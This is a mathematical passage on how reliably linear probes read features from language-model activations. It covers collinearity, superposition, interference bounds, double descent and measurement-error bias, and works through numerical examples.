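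Reading features from an activation is a regression in which the d coordinates of x are the observations, the feature directions are the variables, and the feature strengths a are the unknown coefficients. The least-squares estimate of a is G⁻¹Fᵀx, and its j-th entry is the score from the shortest readout that isolates feature j. Under isotropic noise, the variance of this score is σ²(G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ. For unit-length feature directions, (G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ is the variance inflation factor 1/(1 − Rⱼ²), where Rⱼ² is the share of fⱼ's squared length that lies in the span of the other directions, so 1 − Rⱼ² = ‖q‖². Common rules of thumb in regression treat a factor above 5, or above 10, as a warning. The pair at a cosine of 0.9 has a factor of 5.26, which is above the first limit but below the second.

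Regression software usually fits an intercept, so the standard variance inflation factor is computed from variables with their means subtracted. The model x = Fa + η has no intercept, so (G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ uses the feature directions as they are. The statistical literature has confused the two versions. Stewart (1987), in *Collinearity and Least Squares Regression*, introduced "collinearity indices" for detecting near-dependencies, and a review of that paper describes them as the square roots of variance inflation factors. *Diagnosis and quantification of the non-essential collinearity* rejects that description. The version without mean subtraction is the relevant one for a probe, and its square root is the length of the isolating readout.

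### Groups of similar features

Suppose every pair among k features has the same cosine g. The Gram matrix then has two distinct eigenvalues:

- 1 + (k − 1)g, for the target that weights all features equally
- 1 − g, for every target whose entries add up to zero, such as the difference between two features

The cost of isolating one feature is

(G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ = (1 + (k − 2)g) / ((1 − g)(1 + (k − 1)g))

| Cosine g | Features k | Isolating one | Difference of two | Equal weights on all |
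|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.82 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 5.26 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.01 | 10 | 0.11 |
| −0.09 | 11 | 1.74 | 0.92 | 10 |

For positive g, the worst target multiplies the noise variance by 1/(1 − g), regardless of the number of features. Adding features to the group brings the factor for isolating one of them closer to this limit. If ten features share a large common component but also have substantial components of their own, as at g = 0.5, even the worst target only doubles the noise variance.

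A negative cosine of a given size increases noise more when more features share it. In the last row, the 11 feature directions are nearly perpendicular in pairs, with no cosine larger than 0.09 in absolute value. But because they all point slightly away from one another, they nearly cancel when added together, and a readout that weights them equally has ten times the noise variance of the perpendicular case. G becomes singular when g reaches −1/(k − 1), which is −0.1 for 11 features and −0.01 for 101.

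### When pairwise cosines mislead

Unequal cosines can hide larger problems. Suppose f₁ represents "military", f₂ represents "history" and f₃ represents "military history". Let the first two be perpendicular, and let the third have a cosine of 0.7 with each of them:

| | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| f₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| f₃ | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

The Gram matrix of all three features has eigenvalues 1.99, 1 and 0.01, so the minimum-norm readout for the worst target has a squared norm of about 100. Checking the features in pairs would miss this, because the worst target for two features at a cosine of 0.7 gives a squared norm of only 1/0.3 = 3.3, a third of the value at 0.9.

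The projection of f₃ onto the plane of f₁ and f₂ is 0.7f₁ + 0.7f₂, which has squared length 0.98. The remaining 0.02 lies outside the plane, so f₃ is about 8° from it. The minimum-norm readout that isolates "military history" from "military" and "history" has squared norm 1/0.02 = 50. The readouts for "military" and "history" each have squared norm 25.5, even though these two features are perpendicular to each other.

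The features responsible are those with large entries in the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue. Here the eigenvector is (0.5, 0.5, −0.71), so all three features are involved, and f₃ nearly equals a combination of the other two. *Multicollinearity* proposes a similar diagnostic test for regression, which detects near-dependencies and measures how much each one degrades the estimate of each coefficient. It uses the singular values of the data matrix, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of its Gram matrix. For a probe, the corresponding calculation splits (G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ, the squared norm of the minimum-norm readout for feature j, into one term per eigenvalue. In the example, the smallest eigenvalue accounts for 97.5% of the squared norm for "military" and 99.5% for "military history".

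These numbers are very sensitive to the cosines. Lowering both cosines of 0.7 to 0.69 reduces the worst cost from 100 to 41, and at 0.6 it is only 6.6. At 0.707, f₃ lies exactly in the plane and no readout can isolate it. In general, if one direction has cosine c with each of m perpendicular directions, then

λ_min = 1 − c√m

A direction with a cosine of only 0.1 to each of 100 perpendicular directions is therefore entirely dependent on them.

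Pairwise cosines can still be enough to prove that a set of directions is safe. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, if each feature's absolute cosines with the others sum to at most s < 1, then λ_min is at least 1 − s. For the 11 features with pairwise cosines of −0.09, the sum is 0.9 and the bound of 0.1 is exact. For "military history" the sum is 1.4, so the theorem gives no positive lower bound on λ_min.

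This check rarely helps with large collections. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety, each from the difference in mean activation between stories about the concept and stories about its opposite. Even if these directions were random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, with typical cosines of about 0.016, each row of absolute cosines would add up to about 13. The smallest eigenvalue would be about 0.25, so noise variance would grow by at most a factor of about 4. The smallest eigenvalue is likely to be lower for related concepts, and computing it from the 1,036 × 1,036 Gram matrix is quick.

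Errors in the estimated directions can also make overlaps look smaller than they are. Scherbakov and colleagues compared pairs of directions extracted for the same concept from separate stories. With 8 stories on each side of the contrast, the typical cosine was only 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. With 128 stories it was 0.91 to 0.93. Similar errors would shrink the cosine between two different concepts. If the errors are independent, a true cosine of 0.9 would appear as about 0.39 with 8 stories. The calculated squared norm of the readout that isolates one concept would then be 1.2, when the true directions imply 5.26. With 128 stories it would be about 3.2. A well-conditioned Gram matrix estimated from few examples is therefore weak evidence that the readout is robust to noise.

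### Worst and average targets

Li and colleagues' theorem assumes random noise and takes the worst case over targets, so it identifies the target with the noisiest readout, not the most damaging perturbation of an activation. For a fixed target y, the shortest readout has noise variance σ²yᵀG⁻¹y, which λ_min alone does not determine. An adversary who can move the activation a distance ρ in any direction can shift the score by up to ρ√(yᵀG⁻¹y), which reaches ρ/√λ_min only for the worst target.

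A single small eigenvalue may therefore not matter for a particular probe. If a monitor only has to detect requests that are broadly military or historical, it can give all three features in the earlier example positive scores. The minimum-norm readout for the target (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) has a squared norm of only about 0.5, compared with 3.3 for a target with three equal scores. The statisticians Fox and Monette make the corresponding point about regression, that the variance inflation factor matters only when individual coefficients are of direct interest.

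For a collection of probes with many different targets, the average cost is more informative. If y is equally likely to point in any direction, the average of yyᵀ is I/k, so the average cost is

tr(G⁻¹)/k

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is the average of 1/λᵢ over the eigenvalues, and also the average cost of isolating each feature in turn. A lemma in *Random matrices* (2008) proves that the two sums agree: the inverse squared singular values of a matrix add up to the same total as the inverse squared distances of its rows from the span of the others.

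For the three directions above, the average noise amplification is 33.7 and the worst is 99.5. Adding 97 features perpendicular to these three and to one another leaves the worst at 99.5 but lowers the average to 1.98. The smallest eigenvalue alone would make the whole collection look fragile, even though the noise amplification is only 1 when isolating any of the 97 added features.

### The price of exact separation

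Requiring w·f₂ = 0 exactly is stricter than most uses need. A monitor can often tolerate a small response to "sounds harmful" in exchange for less noise. Suppose the readout must still give f₁ a score of 1 but may give f₂ a score of t. At a cosine of 0.9, the shortest such readout has

‖w‖² = (1 − 1.8t + t²)/0.19

At t = 0 this is 5.26. Allowing t = 0.2 reduces it to 3.58, and t = 0.5 to 1.84. At t = 0.9 the readout is f₁ itself, with length 1.

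Shi and colleagues call a readout's response to other features cross-talk. Its size depends on how much the readout overlaps with those features. This overlap matches the one in G only when each feature's direction is used as its own readout. The minimum-norm readout for feature 1 removes the cross-talk completely, regardless of the effect on noise.

If the strength of feature 2 has variance 1 and is independent of feature 1, the total error variance in reading feature 1 is

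t² + σ²(1 − 1.8t + t²)/0.19

With σ = 0.2, exact separation gives an error variance of 0.21, and the best choice, t = 0.16, gives 0.18. With σ = 0.5, the error variance falls from 1.32 under exact separation to 0.71 at t = 0.51. Exact separation is nearly optimal when noise is small but far from optimal when it is large. Ridge penalties achieve a similar trade-off without requiring a choice of t.

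Evidence from steering suggests that forcing exact separation can cause problems other than noise. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), making all the personality-trait directions perpendicular substantially weakened their effect on the model's behaviour. The suggested explanation is that removing the shared components pushes the directions away from the activations the model normally produces. Ogasawara and colleagues had better results when they steered a model to be less sycophantic but warmer. Adding the two steering vectors gave a warmth score of 30, and using separated coordinates raised it to 42, with sycophancy at 51.5 in both cases. Their method still moves activations along the original trait directions and uses the separated coordinates to decide how far to go, which may explain the difference.

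*Activation-Space Personality Steering* separated only pairs of traits with a cosine above 0.5. Anyone who adopts this rule for readouts should also check the smallest eigenvalue, because a direction with a cosine of exactly 0.5 to each of four perpendicular directions passes the pairwise test even though it is half their sum.

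## Reading features when they outnumber the dimensions

When a layer stores more features (m) than it has dimensions (d), which is called superposition, the feature directions can't be linearly independent. At least m − d of the Gram matrix's m eigenvalues are zero, and the minimum-norm formula no longer applies.

The smallest example has three unit vectors, f₁, f₂ and f₃, 120° apart in a plane. They add up to zero, so if a linear readout gives f₁ a score of 1, its scores for f₂ and f₃ must add up to −1, and no choice of weights can isolate f₁. As Shi and colleagues point out, the activation is the zero vector when all three features are active with equal strength, so no decoder, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish this case from one where no features are active.

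Superposition can still work because only a few features are active on any one input. The other active features disturb the score of a probe for one feature much as noise does.

### Interference between random directions

Suppose a probe reads feature i with w = fᵢ. Its score is

w·x = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ(fᵢ·fⱼ) + w·η

where the sum runs over the other active features. If the directions are random, each cosine fᵢ·fⱼ has mean 0 and variance 1/d. With s other features active at strength 1, the sum has variance s/d, so the standard deviation of the interference is √(s/d). For s = 100 and d = 4,096, this is 0.16.

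This formula includes the number of features active at once, but not the total number of features. Since w has length 1, the interference is equivalent to isotropic noise with σ² = s/d, and its variance adds to that of the actual noise. Unlike noise, the interference is the same every time the model processes the same input, so averaging over repeated runs doesn't reduce it.

An active feature scores 1 on average and an inactive one 0, so a threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations from each mean. A probe for one feature then gives a false positive on about 0.07% of inputs. Most features are rare, so even this small rate can produce many false positives relative to true ones. If m = 100,000 and 100 features are active per input, reading every feature this way produces about 69 false positives per input alongside the 100 true positives. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces the false positives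 to about 0.4 per input but misses 2.7% of the active features.

### Why the pseudoinverse rarely helps

The usual substitute for an inverse that doesn't exist is the pseudoinverse. If the feature directions span the activation space, it reads feature i with

w = (FFᵀ)⁻¹fᵢ

If the feature directions are spread evenly, their total squared overlap with any unit vector is the same, so FFᵀ = (m/d)I and w = (d/m)fᵢ. This is the same readout as before, scaled down by a factor of d/m. With m = 100,000 and d = 4,096, that factor multiplies both the signal and the interference by 0.041, so the probe ranks inputs exactly as before.

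Shi and colleagues show that in this case, with uncorrelated features of equal variance and no noise, the pseudoinverse reduces the squared error of the estimated feature strengths by a factor of m/d, which is 24 here. The reduction comes entirely from shrinking the scores. In units of a feature's variance, the error falls from 23.4 to 0.96, which is only slightly below the error of 1 from always predicting the feature's average strength.

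Random directions are only approximately evenly spread, and the pseudoinverse removes about d/m of the variance in their interference. In the example this is 4%, which lowers the standard deviation from 0.156 to 0.153. If there were only twice as many features as dimensions, it would remove about half the variance.

The pseudoinverse is much more useful when the feature directions share a component. Suppose every pair of features has a cosine of about 0.1 because they all have a component along the same vector u. With 100 other features active, w = fᵢ gives a score about 10 too high. A threshold can correct for the average shift, but the shift changes by 1 whenever the number of active features changes by 10. The pseudoinverse puts almost no weight on u. After rescaling so that feature i scores 1, the interference is back to 0.16, and the variance from isotropic noise is only 11% higher than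 with w = fᵢ.

### Features that occur together

The √(s/d) formula assumes that the contributions of different features are unrelated, so they partly cancel. Suppose instead that 50 features always appear together and each has a cosine of 0.02 with the target. When they appear, they shift the score by 50 × 0.02 = 1.0, as much as the target itself would. If the signs of the cosines were random, the typical shift would be only 0.14.

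Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have cosines nearly this large, so a check for large pairwise overlaps would miss the problem. In terms of the covariance C of the feature strengths, the interference has variance

rᵀCr, where rⱼ = w·fⱼ for each feature other than the target

This is 0.25 if the group is present on half of all inputs, but it would be 0.005 if the 50 features were each present on half of all inputs independently.

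Co-occurrence causes this damage only when the cosines mostly have the same sign. This is more likely than it sounds because features that occur together can also have similar directions, as Prieto and colleagues found. A target that overlaps with one feature in such a group will tend to overlap with the rest.

If the group is known, the remedy adds little noise. The group's members always move the activation along a single vector, the sum of their directions, so w needs to be perpendicular only to that sum. If the 50 directions are perpendicular to one another, the sum has length 7.1 and a cosine of 0.14 with the target. Making w perpendicular to the sum then raises the variance from isotropic noise by only 2%.

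Interference can also help. Prieto and colleagues show that if C has rank at most d, a linear autoencoder can reconstruct all m features exactly, even though their directions overlap. The interference is then proportional to the signal, so it strengthens the score. This benefit lasts only while the features keep co-occurring in the same way. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives "Christmas in July" as an example of a combination that a model may need to recover without the features that usually co-occur.

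### The best readout when co-occurrence is known

When C and the noise covariance are known, one can calculate the linear readout with the smallest mean squared error. Subtract the means first, so that x and aᵢ both average zero. The error is

E[(w·x − aᵢ)²] = wᵀΣw − 2wᵀFcᵢ + Cᵢᵢ

where cᵢ is the i-th column of C and Σ = FCFᵀ + Σ_η is the activation covariance. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

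w = Σ⁻¹Fcᵢ

If Σ is singular, its pseudoinverse replaces the inverse. If the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and there is no noise, the formula reduces to the pseudoinverse readout above. If other features tend to occur with the target, Fcᵢ includes their directions too, because their presence is evidence for the target.

Using that evidence can be dangerous. In the extreme case where "December" and "Christmas" have the same direction, each has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the best readout for "Christmas" is half the sum of the two strengths. It explains 95% of the variance in "Christmas", but it can't distinguish the two features because it gives "Christmas" alone the same score as an equally strong "December" alone.

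A more cautious design treats the other features purely as noise. Let N be the covariance of everything in x except feature i, namely the other features plus η. With N as the noise covariance, the least noisy readout that gives fᵢ a score of 1 is

w = N⁻¹fᵢ / (fᵢᵀN⁻¹fᵢ)

If the target feature is uncorrelated with the other features, the cautious readout has the same direction as the readout that minimises squared error. If it is correlated with them, the cautious readout does worse on data like the training data, but it doesn't use those features as evidence for the target. This makes it the better choice for a monitor that must catch unusual combinations of features.

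### A lower bound on cross-talk

No choice of weights removes all cross-talk. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove a lower bound on the cross-talk for any set of m linear readouts, one per feature, each scaled to give its own feature a score of 1.

Let M be the m × m table of every readout's response to every feature. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its trace is m, but its rank is at most d. For any matrix of rank at most d, the squared trace is at most d times the sum of the squared entries. That sum must therefore be at least m²/d. Subtracting the m diagonal entries and averaging over the rest gives

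mean squared cross-talk ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1))

The largest cross-talk is at least the square root of this, which approaches d^(−1/2) when m is much larger than d. For d = 4,096 and m = 100,000, the bound is 0.0153, while random directions read with w = fᵢ have a typical cross-talk of 0.0156. Better directions or weights could therefore reduce the typical cross-talk by only about 2%. The bound depends on the scaling condition, because without it, shrinking all the weights would make the cross-talk arbitrarily small.

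The bound applies to the whole set of readouts, so a single probe can do much better. For one feature, the smallest possible sum of squared cross-talk is 1/hᵢ − 1, where

hᵢ = fᵢᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹fᵢ

This number, called the leverage of the feature, is between 0 and 1. A feature with leverage 1 can be isolated exactly. The leverages of all m features add up to d, so a high value for one feature leaves less for the others. Anyone with an estimate of F can calculate a feature's leverage hᵢ.

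Borobia and colleagues measured leverage in 40 released matrices. Of these, 24 came from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to write activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, and 16 came from the layers of a language model. With the best linear readouts, random directions came within 0.05% of the lower bound on mean squared cross-talk, but the released matrices exceeded the bound by 0.6% to 20%. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model exceeded it by only 0.4% to 0.65%, so the excess seems to come from what the model learned. The measured directions are only estimates of the model's features, and some are never active.

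A set of features can come close to the bound and still be unreadable. For example, storing two features along every axis of the space reaches the bound exactly but makes the two features on each axis impossible to distinguish.

### How many dimensions linear decoding needs

A probe with low average cross-talk can still fail on some inputs. Among 100,000 random directions, the 100 with the largest positive overlaps with the target would together shift its score by about 5, more than 30 times the typical interference. About eight well-chosen features would shift it by 0.5.

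*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* bounds the number of dimensions needed to rule out such failures. Linear readouts must recover each of the m features to within ε, for every possible set of s active features with strengths between −1 and 1. The designer may choose both the feature directions and the readouts. A number of dimensions proportional to s² log m is enough, and at least a constant times (s²/log s) log(m/s) is necessary.

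The s² comes from the worst case, in which all the cross-talk has the same sign and adds up to about s/√d. Keeping that total below ε requires d to be around s²/ε². With random signs the total is √(s/d), and d only has to be around s/ε².

The lower bound also holds for readouts that differ from the feature directions. If d is too small, the rank of M ensures that every sufficiently large block of features has a large entry. A counting argument then finds one readout with at least 2s large cross-talk terms. At least s of these have the same sign, and activating those features together violates the guarantee.

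Vompa analyses the typical case, in which the directions are random and the set of active features is fixed independently of them. A number of dimensions proportional to s log m is then enough to keep all the errors below ε with high probability. In simulations without noise, a normal approximation to the interference predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare.

The table applies the formulas to s = 100, m = 100,000 and ε = 0.5, with a failure probability of 1% for the random constructions.

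| Decoder | Sets of active features covered | Sufficient dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One set, chosen independently of the directions | 13,000 |
| Linear | Every set | 2.2 million |
| Nonlinear, without noise | Every set | 690 times an unspecified constant |

The 2.2 million figure comes from the proof's random construction, and a better construction might need fewer. The lower bound on recovering feature strengths doesn't settle this, because its constant is also unspecified and it assumes m exceeds 5s³/ε², which is 20 million here.

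Real models probably lie between the two linear cases. The worst case includes feature combinations that never occur in text. The typical case assumes that co-occurrence is unrelated to geometry, but the two are related in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders. A probe should therefore be tested on inputs where groups of related features are active, since a test averaged over ordinary inputs may include few of the damaging combinations.

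Borobia and colleagues give a worst-case result for their 40 matrices. Once 13 to 45 features are active, depending on the matrix, there is at least one feature that no linear probe, even with a threshold, can read correctly in every combination of active features. For the same number of random directions in the same dimension, this failure was guaranteed only with 4 to 40 more active features.

### What a threshold adds

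When the number of features m exceeds the number of dimensions d, linear scores can't match every feature's strength exactly. They can still show correctly whether each feature is present every time, because thresholding removes the effect of any interference smaller than the margin.

Shi and colleagues analyse two features stored in one dimension as x = a₁ − a₂, where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The best linear estimate explains only half the variance of a₁, however small p is. But a threshold at x = 0.5 never gives a false positive for feature 1, and it misses the feature only when both are active, which is 1% of positives if p = 0.01. A low score for linear regression therefore doesn't show that a probe will classify badly.

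Active features must also be strong enough to distinguish from inactive ones. Vompa shows that a threshold separates the two if the smallest active strength is greater than the largest error on an inactive feature plus the largest error on an active one. If interference has a standard deviation of 0.16, a feature active at strength 0.3 is less than two standard deviations above zero, so no threshold detects it reliably.

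Thresholding doesn't avoid the s² growth. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves nearly the same lower bound for binary features classified with a threshold. Adding a bias and an increasing function such as ReLU doesn't help either, because neither changes the order of the scores.

### What a linear probe can't do

A linear probe applies the same weights to every input, so it can't identify which other features are active and subtract their effects, as nonlinear decoders can. Orthogonal matching pursuit, for example, finds the feature that best matches the activation, removes its contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. If such a decoder correctly removed 90 of 100 interfering features, the interference in the earlier example would fall from 0.16 to 0.05. Basis pursuit, which underlies the nonlinear row of the table, instead finds the feature strengths with the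 smallest total absolute value that reproduce the activation.

Both methods need the directions of all the features that might be active, whereas fitting a probe needs only labels for one property. Sparse autoencoders estimate those directions, but their standard encoders calculate each feature's strength with a single linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. Vompa therefore treats these encoders as having the same limits as linear probes, and proposes an encoder that corrects its estimates over several steps.

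## Fitting a probe from limited or noisy data

The readouts above use known feature directions and covariances. In practice, someone fitting a probe has only n labelled activations. A small sample makes some directions look weaker than they are, and the fit puts large, random weights on them.

### Weak directions created by the sample

Suppose the d coordinates of an activation are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Every eigenvalue of the true covariance is then 1, so no direction has low variance. But any sample of n activations will, by chance, vary little along some directions. When n and d are both large, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance range from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². For d = 4,096 and n = 5,000, they range from 0.009 to 3.6. If n is smaller than d, at least d − n of the eigenvalues are zero.

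Let X be the n × d matrix with the training activations as its rows, and let the labels be y = Xw + ε. Here w is the best linear readout and ε is label noise with variance s². If n is greater than d, least squares gives

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = w + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

so the fitted weights have covariance s²(XᵀX)⁻¹. Along an axis of the sample where the sample variance is λ̂, the fitted weight has variance s²/(nλ̂). With the true covariance in place of the sample one, this would be s²/n. The table shows how much the sample increases the variance at d = 4,096.

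| Examples n | Smallest sample eigenvalue | Increase in the worst direction | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.009 | 110 times | 5.5 times |
| 8,192 | 0.086 | 12 times | 2.0 times |
| 41,000 | 0.47 | 2.1 times | 1.1 times |

Label noise is everything in the labels that a linear readout of the activation can't predict. For two equally common classes with labels of 1 and −1 and a separation d′ of 2, s² is 0.5 even if every label is right. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that relevant features missing from the inputs also act as label noise if they are independent of the features present.

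Correlated features make this worse. For normally distributed activations, the label noise adds on average

s² × d/(n − d − 1) × (average of 1/λ)

to ‖ŵ‖², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the true covariance. If half of them are 1.9 and half are 0.1, as in many copies of the harmfulness example, the average of 1/λ is 5.26.

An ordinary test set won't reveal how much input noise a probe's sampling errors let through. *Learning curves for deep structured Gaussian feature models* (Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) shows that when n exceeds d, the error on clean activations is about s²d/(n − d) for any covariance. The covariance doesn't matter because a linear change of coordinates can remove the correlations without changing the predictions of least squares. But that change of coordinates does alter the length of the weights, so two probes with the same clean test error can differ fivefold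 in the isotropic noise that their sampling errors let through.

### The peak near n = d

As n falls towards d, the smallest sample eigenvalue approaches zero and the weight vector becomes very long. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) explains that at n = d, exactly one weight vector reproduces every training label, noise included, and it must be very long. Below n = d, infinitely many weight vectors interpolate the labels (fit them perfectly), and some are short. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, likewise derives the location of the peak from the smallest singular value of X.

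The shortest interpolating fit is

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

This solution has the same form as the minimum-norm readout for known features, but training activations replace the feature directions and labels replace the required scores. Hastie and colleagues note that gradient descent on the squared error reaches it if the weights start at zero. Logistic regression on separable classes approaches the maximum-margin boundary instead.

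For uncorrelated, normally distributed activations with variance 1, the label noise adds on average

- s²d/(n − d − 1) to ‖ŵ‖² when n is greater than d + 1
- s²n/(d − n − 1) when n is less than d − 1

Below the peak, the fitted probe also loses part of the signal. It can only be a weighted sum of the n training activations, so on average it recovers a share n/d of the true w. The next table uses d = 4,096 and two classes with d′ = 2. It shows sensitivity to isotropic noise relative to that of the true w, which has an AUROC of 0.92.

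| Examples n | Share of w recovered | Label noise in ‖ŵ‖², as a multiple of s² | Noise sensitivity | AUROC on clean activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 0.03 | 83 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 24% | 0.32 | 9.5 | 0.63 |
| 2,400 | 59% | 1.4 | 5.8 | 0.67 |
| 4,000 | 98% | 42 | 45 | 0.56 |
| 5,000 | 100% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.67 |
| 41,000 | 100% | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.90 |

With 100 examples the weight vector is very short, but the probe is the most sensitive in the table because it recovers so little signal. Going from 2,400 examples to 4,000 makes the probe almost eight times as sensitive, and its sensitivity doesn't return to the 2,400-example level until about 4,900 examples.

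This rise and fall in error is known as double descent. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), test error peaked near n = d on synthetic and real data, and a small ridge penalty removed the peak. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) describes cases where the peak instead occurs with more examples than dimensions.

The d in these formulas is the number of coordinates the probe uses. Ruben and Pehlevan (2023), in *Learning Curves for Noisy Heterogeneous Feature-Subsampled Ridge Ensembles*, found that the error of a probe fitted to a subset of the coordinates peaks when n equals the size of the subset. Adding coordinates can therefore move a probe to its error peak. With 8,000 examples, a probe on one layer of 4,096 dimensions is well past its peak, but joining two such layers gives 8,192 coordinates and puts the probe almost at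 the peak.

### Correlated features below the peak

When n is below d, the covariance affects both the signal the fit recovers and the noise it picks up. The next table gives results from the limiting formulas of Hastie and colleagues for a covariance with half its eigenvalues at 1.9 (the long axes) and half at 0.1 (the short axes). The last column compares the label-noise part of ‖ŵ‖² with its value for uncorrelated features.

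| Examples | Share of w recovered on long axes | Share recovered on short axes | Label noise in ‖ŵ‖², relative to uncorrelated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = d/10 | 19% | 1% | 1.1 |
| n = d/2 | 81% | 19% | 2.3 |
| n above d | 100% | 100% | 5.3 |

With few examples, the minimum-norm fit relies almost entirely on the long axes. This avoids most of the extra noise from the short axes, but if we fitted a probe for harmful requests this way, it would largely detect what the features "is harmful" and "sounds harmful" have in common.

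The minimum-norm fit can work very well if the long axes contain the information that predicts the label. Hastie and colleagues analyse a model in which every coordinate is a noisy measurement of the same few underlying variables, and the labels depend only on those variables. Past the peak, the test error keeps falling as the number of coordinates grows, because the measurement noise averages out. This may be why probes fitted to a few dozen examples often work, even though they should be close to useless going by the table for uncorrelated features.

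Other interpolating fits also need large weights to fit noisy labels. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, calls a fit memorising if its training error is at most half the lowest achievable test error. For inputs of length 1 spread evenly in all directions, he proves that the weights of any memorising linear model have length at least a constant times √n, with high probability when n and d are large. When d exceeds n, the minimum-norm fit's weights have a length of this order, so no other memorising fit can have weights shorter by more than a constant factor.

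A training error far below the best plausible test error is a practical warning sign of overfitting. Shrinking the weights then requires accepting more training error, for example by using a ridge penalty.

### Bias from noisy training inputs

More data reduces all the random errors above, but it doesn't remove the bias that comes from noise in the training activations. Suppose the labels depend on the clean activation x, but the probe is fitted to x + η, with η independent of x and of the label noise. The covariance of the inputs is then Σ + Σ_η, while their covariance with the labels is still Σw. As n grows, least squares therefore tends to

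(Σ + Σ_η)⁻¹Σw

*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) derives the same expression for isotropic noise.

Suppose two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the target depends only on the first, so w = (1, 0). With isotropic input noise of variance 0.2, the fitted weights approach (0.62, 0.29), which gives the irrelevant coordinate almost half as much weight as the relevant one.

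The true weights are an equal mixture of two eigenvectors, the sum and the difference of the coordinates. Noise shrinks the weight on the sum by a factor of 1.9/2.1 = 0.90 and the weight on the difference by a factor of 0.1/0.3 = 0.33. In the true weights, the sum and the difference cancel on the second coordinate. Because noise shrinks the difference more, they no longer cancel completely, and the fitted probe puts some weight on that coordinate.

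The bias depends on which coordinates are noisy:

| Noise in the training inputs | Fitted weights |
|---|---|
| Variance 0.2 in both coordinates | (0.62, 0.29) |
| Variance 0.2 in the relevant coordinate only | (0.49, 0.46) |
| Variance 0.2 in the irrelevant coordinate only | (1, 0) |
| Covariance 0.2Σ | (0.83, 0) |

The second row applies a formula from Jerzak and Jessee (2025), *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*. If only one variable is noisy, its coefficient shrinks by a factor of r/(r + σ²), where r is the variance left after predicting that variable from the others. Here r is 0.19, so the coefficient falls to 0.49. With uncorrelated coordinates it would fall only to 0.83. In the last row, the noise covariance is proportional to the data covariance, which shrinks the weight vector without changing its direction, so rescaling the probe removes the bias.

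Whether the bias is harmful depends on the probe's purpose. If the activations the probe is used on have the same noise and correlations as the training activations, the biased weights are the best linear weights for estimating the relevant coordinate. In the example with noise in both coordinates, their error variance is 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the true weights. But if the correlation disappears when the probe is used, the error variance of the biased weights rises to 0.32, while that of the true weights stays at 0.20. Biased weights are also misleading evidence about which features matter.

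Jerzak and Jessee correct for measurement error by using two separate measurements of the same quantity. For a probe, one can record each training activation twice with independent noise. The covariance between the two recordings estimates Σ without Σ_η, and using it in place of the covariance of the noisy inputs removes the bias. However, this restores the full weights on low-variance axes, so the corrected probe is more sensitive to isotropic noise when it is used.

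### When noisy inputs cause the peak

Input noise can produce the peak near n = d even if every label is an exact linear function of the clean activation, because the noisy activation no longer determines the label exactly. Ruben and Pehlevan calculated the error when every pair of coordinates has the same correlation c and the inputs are noisy both in training and at use. For coordinates of variance 1, noise variance σ², exact labels and n greater than d, their result for a single unpenalised fit reduces to

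error / signal variance = σ²/(1 − c + σ²) × n/(n − d)

This applies to a target whose weights sum to zero and which therefore compares coordinates with one another. The first factor is the error that remains with unlimited data, and the second is the effect of the finite sample.

With d = 4,096 and σ² = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Correlation c | Unlimited data | n = 41,000 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
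| 0 | 9% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 56% | 277% |

A constant score would have an error of 100%, so with a correlation of 0.9 and 5,000 examples the fitted readout does worse than a constant. The readout does much better when the target depends on what all the coordinates share, because the variance of that signal grows with d. Ruben and Pehlevan derived their formulas with the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from physics, and their simulations closely matched the formulas.

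### Checks before trusting a fit

Without a penalty, the number of examples should be well above the number of coordinates the probe uses. For uncorrelated features, about ten times as many examples as coordinates keeps the worst-direction increase to a factor of two. Tokens from the same text are not independent examples, so 41,000 tokens from 500 prompts provide much less information than 41,000 prompts.

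A small eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix can mean that the features have low variance in that direction, or only that they do in this sample. To tell which, one can find the lowest-variance axes in one half of the data and measure the variance along them in the other half. For uncorrelated features at n = 5,000 per half, the lowest-variance axis would have a variance of 0.009 in the first half and about 1 in the second. If the variance is small in both halves, more examples will reduce the sampling error but won't increase the variance along that axis.

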